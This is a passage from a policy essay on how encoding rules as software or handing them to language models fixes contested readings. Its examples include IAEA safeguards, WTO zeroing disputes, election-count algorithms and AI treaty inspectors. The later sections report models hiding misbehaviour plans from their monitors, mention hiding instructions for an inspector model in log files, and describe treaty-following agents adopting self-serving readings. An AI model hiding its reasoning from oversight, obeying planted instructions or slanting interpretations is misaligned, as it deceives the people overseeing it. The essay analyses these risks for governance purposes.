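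The use of intelligence was especially contentious. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official whom Grant Gevorgyan interviewed for *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026), explains that a state may give the Agency information about another country on condition that the accused country never sees it. The Agency can't verify such information independently and has to look for other evidence. Hibbs notes that Russia had itself given the Agency such information, about South Africa in the early 1990s and Iraq in 2002.

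A few states went further and argued that only the Additional Protocol, not a comprehensive agreement, allows the Agency to verify the absence of undeclared material. Others held that the Agency could follow up signs of undeclared material but could not search for them.

### Whether the authority was always there

Rockwood worked on interpreting safeguards agreements in the IAEA's legal office from 1985 until 2013, so she was partly defending her own work. She argues that the model agreement covers "all" nuclear material, whether or not a state has declared it. Its drafters had rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to "the material reported upon by the state concerned". The Board had also confirmed the wider reading before anyone had thought of the Additional Protocol. The Protocol gives inspectors better tools for using a right they already had. She responds to the idea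 that the Agency may follow up signs of undeclared material but not search for them by recalling a joke told by Hans Blix, then the Director General, about a man who looks for his lost key under a street lamp because it's easier to look there.

The argument from the text is strong, but Rockwood's account of the early years is less convincing. She says that inspectors concentrated on declared material for practical rather than legal reasons. Yet she also refers to a "then-conventional, ill-founded belief" that the Agency's legal authority went no further. If most governments held that belief, critics could argue that twenty years of inspections reflected a shared understanding of the agreements, and that the Agency later departed from it.

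The safeguards expert Valery Bytchkov takes a position between the two. According to Mayhew, Bytchkov compares the Agency's power to check for undeclared material to a "sleeping genie" that Iraq woke up. Inspectors had a broad right but few practical ways to use it, because the first part of the model agreement sets out principles that cover the whole state, while the second part contains procedures designed around individual facilities.

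The Board's decisions of 1991 to 1993 supported a broader reading of the Agency's authority, even if the early practice expressed a narrow one. The Board made these decisions openly, and they directly addressed whether the Agency could look for undeclared material. According to Rockwood, Russia had supported the early efforts to strengthen safeguards. The Agency's legal authority to look for such material therefore seems secure.

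Rockwood shows that the Agency's inspectors may look for a secret plant, but not that the Secretariat alone may decide how to use this authority, including which paths to a bomb matter most and what counts as good cooperation. Mayhew thinks that a technical change of this kind doesn't need the Board's approval, but it can still affect the state considerably. For example, a government that used to receive four visits a year at its reactor may now receive one, along with questions about a university laboratory that inspectors had previously ignored.

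### What the critics obtained

The Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014, and the supplementary document answered some of their objections. The 2013 report had listed the six factors the Agency used, but the new document called the list "exhaustive", which meant officials could not add a seventh. It also stated that the concept was no substitute for the Additional Protocol. Mayhew reports that even some of the strongest critics received the document well.

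The Secretariat kept a good deal of discretion. For example, governments had asked what "safeguards relevant information" meant, and the document defines it as information that is relevant to implementing safeguards and contributes to soundly based conclusions. This nearly circular definition leaves officials to judge what is relevant.

The General Conference has since repeated the Secretariat's promises in its own resolutions. The IAEA's *Strengthening the effectiveness and improving the efficiency of Agency safeguards* (2024), a resolution adopted that September, welcomes the assurance that the concept does not change the interpretation of anyone's rights or obligations. It also encourages the Secretariat to continue with State-level approaches. The resolution is better evidence that members accept the method than the Board's decision to take note of a document, though it mentions questions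 that some members still have.

The Agency began revising the method again in 2019 to make the plans more consistent, and finalised a new procedure in 2024. Analysts now estimate how long a state would need to complete each path to a bomb, and class the path as near term (two years or less), medium term or long term (five years or more). Shorter paths and those involving more sensitive material get more verification. By June 2025 the Agency had applied the procedure to 45 states. The expected number of inspections and similar visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of them, and rose slightly in a few.

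The Agency maintains that this procedure, too, changes nobody's rights and involves no new interpretation. It relies on a paragraph of the model agreement that directs it to concentrate on material from which a state could readily make weapons. That paragraph supports the general approach, but the Agency set the cut-offs of two and five years in its own procedure. Other cut-offs would also have been consistent with the agreement and would have given some states more or fewer inspections.

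The Secretariat discussed the procedure with 25 members of the Board. Experts from Russia and other states helped it estimate how long a secret facility would take to process enough material for a bomb. But Russia has still not accepted the State-level concept. In a 2025 statement for the Russian delegation at a meeting on the NPT, Mikhail Kondratenkov asked for a comprehensive report that the Board could consider and approve. In May 2026, he told the NPT review conference that until the Board has such a report, the use of State-level approaches "remains merely an experiment" by the Secretariat and interested states.

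Statements like this make it hard to claim that all IAEA members have agreed to the concept. But their legal effect is limited, because each safeguards agreement is between the Agency and one state. If that state accepts how the Agency inspects it, an objection from Russia has little bearing on what their agreement means. Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, has no comprehensive agreement of its own. The objection has not stopped the inspections either. An inspected state can resist more directly by refusing particular inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 when it barred several of the Agency's most experienced ones.

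### The WTO's missing judges

The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) tried harder to keep control of interpretation. Under its founding agreement, only they can adopt binding interpretations of the trade rules, by a three-quarters majority. Rulings in disputes "cannot add to or diminish" members' rights and obligations. From 1995, an Appellate Body of seven members heard appeals on points of law. Its rulings took effect unless every WTO member, including the winner of the case, agreed to reject them.

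One long dispute concerned anti-dumping duties, which a country may charge on imports that a foreign firm sells for less than it charges in its home market. Suppose a firm charges $100 for a product at home and sells two in the United States, one for $80 and one for $120. The average export price is $100, so there is no dumping on average. American officials often used a method called zeroing, which counts the $80 sale as $20 of dumping and the $120 sale as zero instead of minus $20. This gives $20 of dumping on $200 of sales, or 10 percent.

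The WTO's anti-dumping agreement does not mention zeroing, but the Appellate Body ruled against it in a series of cases. The United States protested that negotiators had tried and failed to agree on a ban, and that the Appellate Body had imposed one. It also relied on a clause, inspired by *Chevron*, that protects a national authority's reading if the agreement permits more than one. The Appellate Body replied that the agreement, properly interpreted, did not permit zeroing, so the clause did not protect the American reading. American judges could avoid deferring to agencies under *Chevron* in the same way.

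The United States could easily notice these readings, because the Appellate Body published its reasons and the losing government had to change its practice. Overriding them was harder, because three-quarters of the members would have had to adopt a different interpretation, which they have never done on any subject. But appointing someone to the Appellate Body required consensus, so a single government could prevent it. The Obama administration blocked a second term for one member in 2016, citing rulings that it thought went too far. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, complaining that the Appellate Body was creating new obligations, treating its own rulings as precedent and missing its deadlines.

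In 2019 other governments offered to adopt a decision restating the limits on the Appellate Body's powers. The United States refused, arguing that the existing rules were already clear and that repeating them would not make anyone follow them. That December the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case, and it has had no members since the last one's term ended in November 2020. The Biden administration continued to block appointments, and by early 2025 the United States had refused more than 80 times to start filling the seats.

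A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to a body with no members, which keeps the ruling from taking effect. The European Union, China and others have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. The United States could not use its veto over appointments to correct the Appellate Body's reading of a single clause, so it ended up stopping appeals on every subject, including those on which it had no complaint.

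## Writing a rule as code means choosing a reading

The safeguards agreements gave no figures, so the IAEA's analysts had to choose their own cut-offs when they wrote their latest procedure, and they chose two and five years. A programmer who turns a rule into code makes many such choices. The two states that limited "a training run" to 10^26 operations did not say whether the limit applies to each job or each model, and whoever builds their AI inspector will find other ambiguities in the same sentence.

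Some of these choices look like technical details, and the people who make them may not think of them as interpretation. The choices matter most when two programs return different verdicts and a careful lawyer could defend either.

### Defining the terms

An American who sells her home can keep part of the profit tax-free if she owned it and lived in it for periods adding up to at least two of the five years before the sale. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) use this law in *Catala* to introduce their programming language for statutes, designed so that lawyers and programmers can work on the same text. They think tax law mostly leaves little room for interpretation. But the language, as they describe it, stores every length of time as a number of days, so whoever encodes the law has to decide how many days make two years. Two calendar years have 730 days, or 731 if they include a 29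 February. A seller who lived in the house for exactly 730 days, spread over several stays, might qualify under one definition and fail under the other. A US Treasury regulation settled the point by accepting either 24 full months or 730 days.

The agreement between the two states also needs to define "training". Suppose a developer uses 3×10^25 operations to have an existing model write practice problems, and 8×10^25 to train a new model on them. If preparing the problems is part of the training run, the total is 1.1×10^26, which is over the limit. If a training run includes only adjusting the new model's parameters, the total is 8×10^25, which is 80 percent of the limit.

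*Converting copyright legislation into machine-executable code* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2021) tested how much legally trained people differ when they encode the same text. The three coders were research assistants who had already worked together encoding Australian legislation. In the first week of the experiment, each separately encoded four copyright exceptions, which allow fair use of a work for research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. Their encoded rules were on average only 4.27 percent similar.

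At the start of the second week, the coders met online for two hours to agree on the key terms. They then separately coded three other provisions of the same Act, which cover the rights copyright gives, the works it protects and what infringes it. This time the average similarity was 57.64 percent.

The first figure sounds worse than it is because it compares the encoded rules, not the verdicts they would give. Two coders who divide a condition differently can write dissimilar programs that decide every case the same way. The meeting may also not explain all of the improvement, since the coders had a week's practice by then and were encoding different provisions. But even with an agreed list of terms, they still interpreted the provisions differently. They had trouble with vague words, for example, and with lists of examples that didn't make clear what else was covered.

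### What counts as one violation

In 2013 *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, reported an experiment on speed limits. The paper was for a robotics and law conference at Stanford, which Robohub covered in *We Robot Conference* (2013). As the Oxford blog Practical Ethics explains, speeding seems ideal for automation because a driver's reasons don't affect whether she is liable. A program apparently only has to compare her speed with the limit.

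The researchers recorded a car's speed during an hour-long drive and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write programs that would issue tickets. They told one group to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. They gave a third group a detailed specification that had been through legal review. For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a ticket for every reading above the limit.

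One cause of this range, according to the paper as quoted on the technology news site Slashdot, was that the programmers had to decide whether to count each reading above the limit as a separate offence or a run of consecutive readings as one. If a car travels slightly too fast for ten minutes and the sensor takes a reading every second, the first method gives 600 tickets and the second gives one. A program that ignores small excesses, as many police officers do, gives none. An officer rarely has to think about how to count offences, because she stops the car and writes one ticket.

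The programmers had no legal training, and few courts would uphold 600 tickets for ten minutes of driving, so the full range of results overstates how much the law leaves open. The third group's results are more informative. Its specification reduced the differences between programs, but did not remove them, because whoever wrote it had already made many of the choices that the programmers would otherwise have made.

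The unit of counting could matter in a treaty too. Suppose two states agree that either may withdraw after three violations by the other, and a developer in one of them passes the limit in March but keeps training until June. An inspector that checks the running total once a month would report one violation if it counts the whole run, but four if it counts each check, which would entitle the other state to withdraw.

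### The order of the steps

Italy's electoral law is the best evidence so far of how much such choices can matter. Of the 400 members of the Chamber of Deputies, 245 win their seats by proportional representation in 27 constituencies. National vote totals determine how many of these seats each party or coalition gets. In 2022, the centre-right coalition got 114 and the Five Star Movement 41.

Under Article 83(1)(h) of the law, officials then distribute each party's seats among the constituencies. They divide the party's votes in a constituency by the number of votes needed for a seat there. If the answer is 1.68, the party gets one seat and has a remainder of 0.68. The leftover seats go to the parties with the largest remainders, but officials must skip any party that has already reached its national total. Finally, they move seats from parties with too many to parties with too few.

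Each of these instructions is clear, but the law does not specify when officials should check whether a party has "already" reached its total. Silvia Crafa, a computer scientist at the University of Padua, identified at least three ways to carry out the procedure:

| Reading | Order of work | When officials exclude full parties |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finish each constituency before starting the next | Continuously |
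| B | Allocate whole seats in every constituency, then go round again to allocate leftover seats | Continuously during the second round |
| C | Allocate whole seats in every constituency, then go round again to allocate leftover seats | Once, between the two rounds |

Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, ran all three readings on the votes from the 2022 election. The readings gave different results in Sardinia, where two seats were left over. The first went to the centre-right under both A and C. Under C, the second went to the Five Star Movement, which had a remainder of 0.678. Under A, it went to the centre-left, whose remainder was 0.006, because by the time the program reached Sardinia, the Five Star Movement had passed its national total and another party had filled its allocation.

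Four deputies who won seats under C lost them under A, and four other candidates took their places. One of the four who lost seats was Umberto Bossi, the founder of the Lega party. The votes and each party's number of seats were the same under both.

These results for A depend on taking the constituencies in the order used in the official worksheets. Reversing the order replaced six deputies with six others. Coppola also tried A with 1,000 random orders and got 560 different outcomes. Only 74 of the orders gave the same Chamber as C. With 292 of the 1,000 orders, one or two seats stayed empty because no eligible party remained to take them. With another 89, all the seats were filled but one moved to a different party.

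Reading B left two seats empty even in the official order. Italy used a similar method under a 1993 law, and it also left seats empty in 1994, 1996 and 2001. Officials filled the empty seats by a procedure that is not in the current text.

Officials use reading C, which gives the same result whatever the order, as long as there are no ties. Coppola's program for C matched the official winner in 389 of the 391 seats it covered. The Chamber's elections committee is investigating the remaining two because of problems with other parts of the law. The match is limited evidence for C, because 146 of those seats went to winners of single-member districts, whom this clause does not affect, and A would have matched 385. The minutes of the national electoral office are better evidence, because Coppola could check the intermediate calculations as well as the names, and those calculations agreed closely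 with his program's.

Coppola tests whether a program performs the operations in the text, in some order that the text allows. He does not claim that a court would accept all three readings. A lawyer could argue that the law's final step, in which officials take seats from parties that have too many, makes no sense under B, because B never gives a party too many. She could also argue that voters' equality rules out A, because A's result depends on an arbitrary order. If those arguments succeed, the clause is badly drafted but not underdetermined in the sense used here, because accepted methods of interpretation leave only C. The figure of 560 describes only one reading, under random orders that an election office would be unlikely to use.

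Still, officials seem to have taken C from manuals and past practice, not from the statute. Lawyers can easily miss a gap like this because they usually look for an ambiguous word or sentence, and article 83(1)(h) has none. The difficulty only appears when someone carries out the instructions in several constituencies and has to decide what to do next. Checking the results might not reveal it either, because A and C gave every party the same number of seats in the official order.

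The order of steps could matter just as much for the training limit. Suppose the two states agree to disregard training below 10^24 operations, and a developer trains one model in 200 jobs of 9×10^23 each. A program that removes small jobs before adding gets a total of zero, while one that adds the jobs first gets 1.8×10^26, which is above the cutoff and therefore counts.

### Certified software in New South Wales

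Voters in local elections in New South Wales, Australia, rank the candidates. If a candidate gets more votes than she needs, some of her ballots pass to the voters' next choices. The state's 2005 rules seem to limit this to ballots she received in the "last transfer", but they do not define that term. Conway, Blom and colleagues (2016), in *An analysis of New South Wales electronic vote counting*, rebuilt the official counting program from its published specification and reran the 2012 elections.

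In the town of Griffith, a candidate named Paul Rossetto received 83 votes in earlier rounds from candidates who had already won, then 99 from an eliminated candidate, which gave him enough to win. The official software treated all 182 votes as the last transfer. In a similar case in 2008, older software had treated only the votes from the final round that way, so the rule in use changed with the software.

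The change probably decided who sat on the council. The law has officials choose at random which ballots to pass on, so the researchers could only estimate each candidate's chances. Rina Mercuri, who lost, had about a 10 percent chance of winning a seat with 182 votes available, but would have had about a 91 percent chance with 99.

The researchers call the 2012 method an error, and the state's electoral commission corrected it after they pointed it out. The commission's specification had described one method in words and a different one in its outline of the program. An expert had certified that the specification followed the law, and a testing company had certified that the software followed the specification, but neither noticed the contradiction.

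The rule for breaking ties is a better example of two reasonable readings. When candidates tie for last place, officials look back at earlier rounds to decide which one to eliminate. Suppose three candidates have these totals:

| Round | Candidate X | Candidate Y | Candidate Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rounds ago | 38 | 30 | 35 |
| Last round | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Now | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If officials go back to the most recent round in which all three had different totals, they eliminate Y. If they go back to the most recent round in which one candidate was behind the other two, they eliminate X. In the neighbouring Australian Capital Territory, the statute required the first method, but the official software used the second. Election officials knew about the difference, and Conway and colleagues agree that the software's method is more sensible. The difference had not affected any result, but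 the territory would have broken such a tie by a rule its legislature had not enacted.

New South Wales had almost the same problem. Conway and colleagues chose a reading like the Australian Capital Territory's, then learned that the commission had programmed a different one, which they also considered reasonable. The commission had not published its choice when they wrote. A three-way tie of this kind is extremely rare, but if a candidate had lost one, neither the law nor the specification would have contained the rule that eliminated her.

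### Defaults and missing data

Laws often state a general rule and then list exceptions, and a program needs a default for cases where nobody has shown whether an exception applies. The default determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose the training agreement exempts medical models, and a job in the logs has no label. If the program treats unlabelled jobs as medical, a state can avoid the limit by leaving out labels, but if it treats them as non-medical, it may flag a hospital's research project as a violation by the state.

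The programmer must also decide how the program handles missing records. Suppose a data centre can perform 2×10^24 operations a day, its logs for a training run are missing for ten days, and the remaining logs show 9×10^25 operations. If she counts the missing days as zero, the run is at 90 percent of the 10^26 limit. If she assumes the machines ran at full capacity, the missing days add 2×10^25 operations and the run is 10 percent over the limit. If she assumes half capacity, the total is exactly 10^26, and the verdict depends on whether the rule forbids reaching the limit or only exceeding it.

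Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, faced similar problems when encoding South Korea's definition of a small or medium-sized company. The status brings tax and other benefits, and depends partly on a company's average revenue over three years. Revenue figures for 2012 were missing, so Bae averaged two years for the decisions about 2015. Bae also had to choose between a company's own revenue and the consolidated figure that includes its subsidiaries.

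Bae then compared the program's answers with the status that listed companies had reported for themselves in 10,901 annual reports covering 2015 to 2023. The program's answers matched the companies' 89.1 percent of the time when it used consolidated revenue where available, and 86.3 percent when it used each company's own revenue. Companies that outgrow the limit keep their status for a three-year grace period, and starting this period one report later reduced the match to 87.3 percent. A gap of two or three percentage points represents hundreds of cases in which the choice of reading could decide whether a company is entitled to benefits.

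When South Korea changed its definition of small and medium-sized companies, it let companies that had qualified under the old definition keep their status until 31 March 2018. It added that these companies would not count as small or medium-sized under the ordinary grace period. This could mean that they could not use the grace period until that protection ended, or that they could never use it. Bae found no court ruling or official guidance on which reading was correct.

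The two readings gave different answers in 189 of the annual reports. The companies' own statements fitted the stricter reading in 130 of them and the more generous one in 59. This suggests that most companies understood the clause strictly, though Bae accepts that it does not settle what the clause means. It also suggests that companies in the same legal position were following different rules, which is likely when each has to interpret an unclear text separately.

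### How far this applies to treaties

These studies show that people can write a text and apply it for years without settling which of several programs would implement it correctly. None of the studies involved a treaty, so they can't show how often this would affect a verdict under an arms control agreement.

A treaty might leave fewer gaps, since a limit on training might have only a few steps, while Article 83(1)(h) has many. Negotiators could also work with engineers from the start, whereas the researchers in these studies were encoding texts that lawmakers had written for people to read. But treaty parties often leave a point vague because they cannot agree on it, and a treaty may have official versions in several languages. The state under inspection can also change its behaviour once it works out how the program counts.

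The studies also depended on the kind of data that an AI inspector is supposed to keep private. Coppola could test three readings of the law because Italy publishes election results for every municipality. Conway and colleagues found the mistake in Griffith because the commission had published each round's results online. A government that receives only reports of violations could not run a second program on the same data to see whether the verdict changes. Using a language model to read the treaty would add a further difficulty, because the model would make some of the interpretive choices itself.

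### Programmers as policymakers

The American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers who build government systems make policy without the authority to do so. They can change what a rule requires without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs, and the public, legislators and judges usually can't read the code to detect the change.

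Citron's main example was a computer system that Colorado used to decide who could receive public benefits. Programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into it. Most of these were plain errors, which better testing could have caught without any public consultation. Her argument is stronger when a programmer chooses between two defensible readings, because testing cannot settle that choice.

An agency could respond that its code is only an interpretation of its own rules, which the law lets it make without inviting comments. This defence is reasonable for small choices but weak when staff have to follow the program's output, because the code then works as a binding rule. There are also too many lines to consult on individually. Coppola's program has about 1,170, and no agency could hold a consultation on each, so somebody would have to notice the choices in the code and pick out the ones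 that matter.

Supporters of "rules as code" instead want governments to publish official versions of their rules that computers can use, ideally written at the same time as the legal text. A 2020 OECD working paper, quoted by the research project COHUBICOL, describes this as "a fundamental transformation of the rulemaking process itself". At present, every company or agency that automates a rule has to interpret it separately. Supporters argue that officials were always making choices about interpretation, usually without telling anyone, and that writing an official program makes those choices public while lawmakers can still change them.

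The Italian case supports them. Officials were using reading C before Crafa showed that the text allowed other readings, and she has since drafted an amendment that would write C into the law. Merigoux and colleagues found a mistake in the French government's calculation of family benefits when they translated the rules into Catala. The Australian Capital Territory publishes its vote-counting code, which allowed university researchers to find several problems in it.

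But publishing an encoding reveals the choice of reading only if someone looks for it. An official encoding may also give one reading more authority than it deserves, because companies will build their systems around it and courts may hesitate to disrupt those systems. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) explains that people long thought of coding a law as largely literal translation, and that researchers have only more recently begun to question this. Lawmakers who still think of it that way are unlikely to ask the programmers what they had to decide.

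## Inspectors that read the text with a language model

The two states in the training example could try to avoid a programmer's choices by using a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead of writing a program. They could give it the text of their agreement and the data centre's logs, and ask it whether there has been a violation. Nobody would need to decide in advance whether the limit applies to each job or to each model.

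The question would still come up if the logs again showed a job of 7×10^25 operations and a later one of 5×10^25 on the same model. An inspector that reports only violations either reports this case or doesn't, so it applies encoding A or encoding B whether or not anyone intended it to.

### Where the reading is

If an engineer chose encoding A, another engineer can find the line of code that compares each job with the limit. A language model's verdict has several sources. Its developer trained it on text in which "training run" presumably appears far more often in engineers' writing than in treaties, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. The inspector's operator adds instructions, such as to read limits strictly, and perhaps some worked examples. A single example that treats a resumed job as part of the earlier run could push the verdict towards B.

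The parties can read the instructions and examples, but these settle only the points their writers thought of. The rest depends on the model's parameters. Coppola's program for the Italian election has about 1,170 lines, whereas even a mid-sized language model has tens of billions of parameters, and nobody can read through them to find out how the model counts training runs. Researchers have made some progress in tracing how models represent concepts, but not enough for a treaty lawyer to check a model's interpretation that way.

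It is easier to ask the model for its reasons. In 2025 the law professors Deeks and Hollis, in *Large Language Models and International Law*, described asking ChatGPT how it identifies customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. ChatGPT described the textbook method, which is to look for evidence of what states do and believe. In a separate chat about how it worked technically, it replied that it predicts likely words and does not weigh such evidence as it answers. (The second reply is also a prediction of likely words, so it proves little by itself, but it matches how engineers describe these systems.)

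ChatGPT said that ten countries in the Global South accept that a state is responsible for private groups it controls. When asked for sources, it gave a single document for all ten, a report on equality for gay, bisexual and transgender people in Africa. The report mentions control once and contains nothing about what those ten governments believe.

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which this written reasoning reflected the real influences on an answer better than earlier models' explanations did. But the paper also cites experiments in which developers penalised a model for writing down plans to misbehave, and the model learned to hide the plans.

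Governments might accept a model they can't see into if they have tested it on many cases and agree with its verdicts. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that people already trust judges whose minds they can't read. It also raises the objection that a human judge probably understands legal concepts much as the law's drafters did, and a model may not. Besides, a test covers only the cases somebody thinks of. If nobody tests the case of two jobs on one model with a gap between them, the parties won't learn how the inspector counts them.

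### How often models disagree

Language models, like human coders, disagree about what a text requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) took 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic had published to guide its chatbot Claude. Five openly available models, made by Alibaba, Google and Meta, read real conversations between people and a chatbot and answered yes or no to whether the chatbot's reply complied with each rule. The researchers tested all 56 rules on 1,000 conversations, and the five most disputed rules on 5,000.

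They measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of models that gave each answer. The result is 0 when all five models give the same answer, 0.72 when one differs and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. The models failed to agree 94 percent of the time on the most disputed rule, which requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", and 21 percent of the time on a rule about respecting freedom of thought, expression and religion.

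These figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the verdict would change if an operator replaced one of the five models with another. Five models form ten pairs. When one model dissents, four of the pairs disagree, and when the models split three to two, six do. So on the equality rule, a random replacement would change the verdict in between 38 percent (0.94 × 0.4) and 56 percent (0.94 × 0.6) of conversations. On the rule about freedom of thought, the range is 8 to 13 percent.

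Much of the disagreement about equality probably arises because most conversations have nothing to do with it. A chatbot that explains how to boil an egg has not clearly recognised anybody's rights, so one model may classify the answer as a breach while another may treat the rule as inapplicable.

He and colleagues then tried telling every model to use the same method to interpret the rules. They wrote twelve methods based on principles that American judges use. One is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, another is to serve the rule's purpose, and another is to assume that anything missing from a list was left out deliberately.

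| The reply must... | No method | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and clearly prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

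The best method for each rule reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third, but it differed from rule to rule, and an operator would not know in advance which one to choose. Giving no method is not neutral, because without one all five models tended to read rules broadly, though there were a few rules that most of them read more narrowly.

Rewriting the rules seemed to work much better. He and his colleagues had a small model propose new wordings and looked for ones that led to the same verdict under all twelve methods. For the five rules they rewrote, average disagreement fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

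But the twelve interpreters in this test were one model given twelve different instructions, so their agreement doesn't show that different models would agree. The equality rule caused the least disagreement of any rule when one model applied the different methods (0.03), but the most when different models read it (0.81).

The rewriting also changed what some rules required. One rule originally told the chatbot to "discourage and oppose" torture, and the new version told it not to "promote or condone" torture. The reply about boiling an egg clearly satisfies the new version but arguably breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the two wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. A treaty's drafters could approve an amendment in the same way, thinking that they were only making the text clearer. (The reviewers did object when another automatic method turned a duty to minimise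 long-term risks to humanity into a duty to include an original song or rhyme.)

All five models date from 2024 or 2025 and are much weaker than the leading models of autumn 2026, so the exact figures are out of date. The rules are also vaguer than a limit of 10^26 operations. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but greater capability doesn't enable a model to determine which of two defensible readings the parties would have chosen. Current models may well agree more often, partly because their developers train them on much the same text. This would make the inspector more predictable, but it would not show that the two governments had agreed to the models' reading.

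### The wording of the question

The same model may also give different answers when someone rewords a question. *Treaty-Following AI* treats this as an unsolved problem, because even slight changes in a prompt can affect a model's legal conclusions. The operator in the training example might ask, "Did any training run exceed the limit?" or "Has this state kept its training within the limit?" The first wording could lead the model to check each job separately and the second to add the jobs up, though a diplomat might think the two questions mean the same thing.

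The state under inspection also writes part of the prompt, because the model reads that state's logs. Labelling the second job "new run" favours encoding A, while "continued from checkpoint" favours B, and the state's engineers could honestly use either label. A dishonest state could hide instructions to the inspector in its files, a well-known attack on language models. Fixed code that adds up operations would not be affected by the labels or the hidden instructions.

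If a treaty has official texts in English and Chinese, a model's verdict might also depend on which text it reads. Or the model might use each text to clarify the other, as a careful lawyer does.

### A new version of the model

Suppose the inspector uses one version of a language model for three years, and this version counts each job separately. The operator then installs a newer version, which scores higher on every test of legal reasoning but adds together all the jobs done on one model. A state that was complying under the old version is now in violation, even though the agreement, the instructions, the examples and the logs have not changed.

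That state would protest, and the parties would discover the change, but they might miss one in the other direction. If the old version added the jobs together and the new one counts them separately, the reports stop, and the other state may conclude that its partner has started to behave better.

The EPA's switch from furnaces to whole plants in 1981 changed the rule for the steelworks just as abruptly, but the agency had to publish its new definition, and environmental groups challenged it in court. Engineers who install a new model may regard the work as maintenance and may not know that its reading of the rule has changed. Developers usually describe a new version by its test scores, and no standard test covers what counts as one training run. The developer may not know either, if the change is a side effect of training the model for something else.

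An operator who moves to a new version of a model can't assume that the old instructions will produce the same reading. A study by He and colleagues found that models differ in how readily they change their verdicts when told to use a particular method, and that Google's Gemma 2 was especially sensitive. Instructions carefully adjusted for one version may therefore have too much or too little effect on the next.

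If the parties decided never to replace the model, they would need a way to check that the inspector still runs the agreed version with the agreed instructions. The model would also lack information about training methods invented after its own training ended, and the states it inspects would have years to learn how to fool it.

### An agent that applies the treaty to itself

The *treaty-following* agent described earlier would use a language model to interpret a treaty before it acts. *Treaty-Following AI*, published in December 2025, suggests a procedure along these lines:

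1. The agent looks for anything in its task that might breach the treaty.
2. It finds the relevant provision and works out the plausible readings, using the rules of interpretation that apply to the treaty.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law, or the rulings of a tribunal that the treaty has set up, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach, and refuses if the risk is higher than the treaty allows.

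In the second step, the agent applies the Vienna Convention unless the parties have agreed on special rules. Suppose a state tells its agent to start the second training job. The agent might weigh the treaty's text and purpose and the parties' later conduct under Article 31, and conclude there is a 60 percent chance that the jobs count together, which would make the second one a breach. An agent allowed to accept a 10 percent risk of breach would refuse, and one allowed to accept 70 percent would go ahead, though both interpret the treaty the same way. Whoever sets the acceptable risk therefore decides much of what the treaty requires in practice.

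The agent also works for one of the parties. When developers train a model on people's ratings, it can learn to tell users what they want to hear. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that an agent might prefer a strained reading that suits its own state, or assume unlikely facts that would make the action lawful. In the training example, it might decide that a small change to the data makes the second job a new project. A government lawyer is also tempted to favor her own state, but she usually expects the other side's lawyers to respond. The agent decides alone before it acts, and the other state's agent may decide the opposite.

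The proposal in *Treaty-Following AI* limits the legal damage that a bad reading can do. It uses the treaty's text as a technical limit on the agent's conduct, without making the agent a legal actor with its own duties. It would also keep final authority over interpretation with independent human experts, and it does not oblige the other state to accept the agent's reading.

An inspector's reading need not be legally binding either, but its mistakes are harder to catch than those of a state's agent. If the agent wrongly starts a job, an inspector may notice, but there may be nobody checking the inspector.

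*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents could save computing time by consulting a database of how other agents reasoned in similar cases. This would make them more consistent, but the earlier reasoning would also work like precedent. Agents could repeat one lenient reading in thousands of other cases, and a series of small steps could lead them to interpretations far from the text, as happened with the parking wardens.

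### When volume outweighs authority

In treaty law, the weight of a text depends on who wrote it. A short exchange of letters in which two governments agree on what "a training run" means counts for far more than a thousand articles by scholars, but the articles make up far more of the text a language model learns from.

Deeks and Hollis suspect that a model's answers depend more on how much text supports a view than on where the text came from. They asked ChatGPT what happens when a state joins a treaty but attaches an exception, called a reservation, that the treaty doesn't permit. The UN's Human Rights Committee has claimed that such a state may be bound by the whole treaty, without its exception. The United States and some other governments disagree. ChatGPT's first answer seemed to favour the Committee, although states, not the Committee's experts, make the law.

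One answer is thin evidence, and Deeks and Hollis acknowledge that they lack the data to prove their suspicion. If they are right, though, governments have a new way to influence a treaty's meaning. A state that wanted "a training run" to mean a single job could publish statements and pay for articles that use the phrase that way, then wait for developers to train their next models on them. It would not have to persuade the other party. The United Nations could build its own model from official documents, but Deeks and Hollis point out that states could still try to influence it through the number and content of the documents they submit.

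They also expect people to start treating models' answers as the law. Lawyers would then repeat those answers in their own writing, and later models would learn from it.

An inspector's operator can probably reduce the problem by supplying the agreement and the parties' letters with every question and instructing the model to put them above everything else. But it is hard to know how far such instructions outweigh what the model has already learned.

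### What a model can take into account

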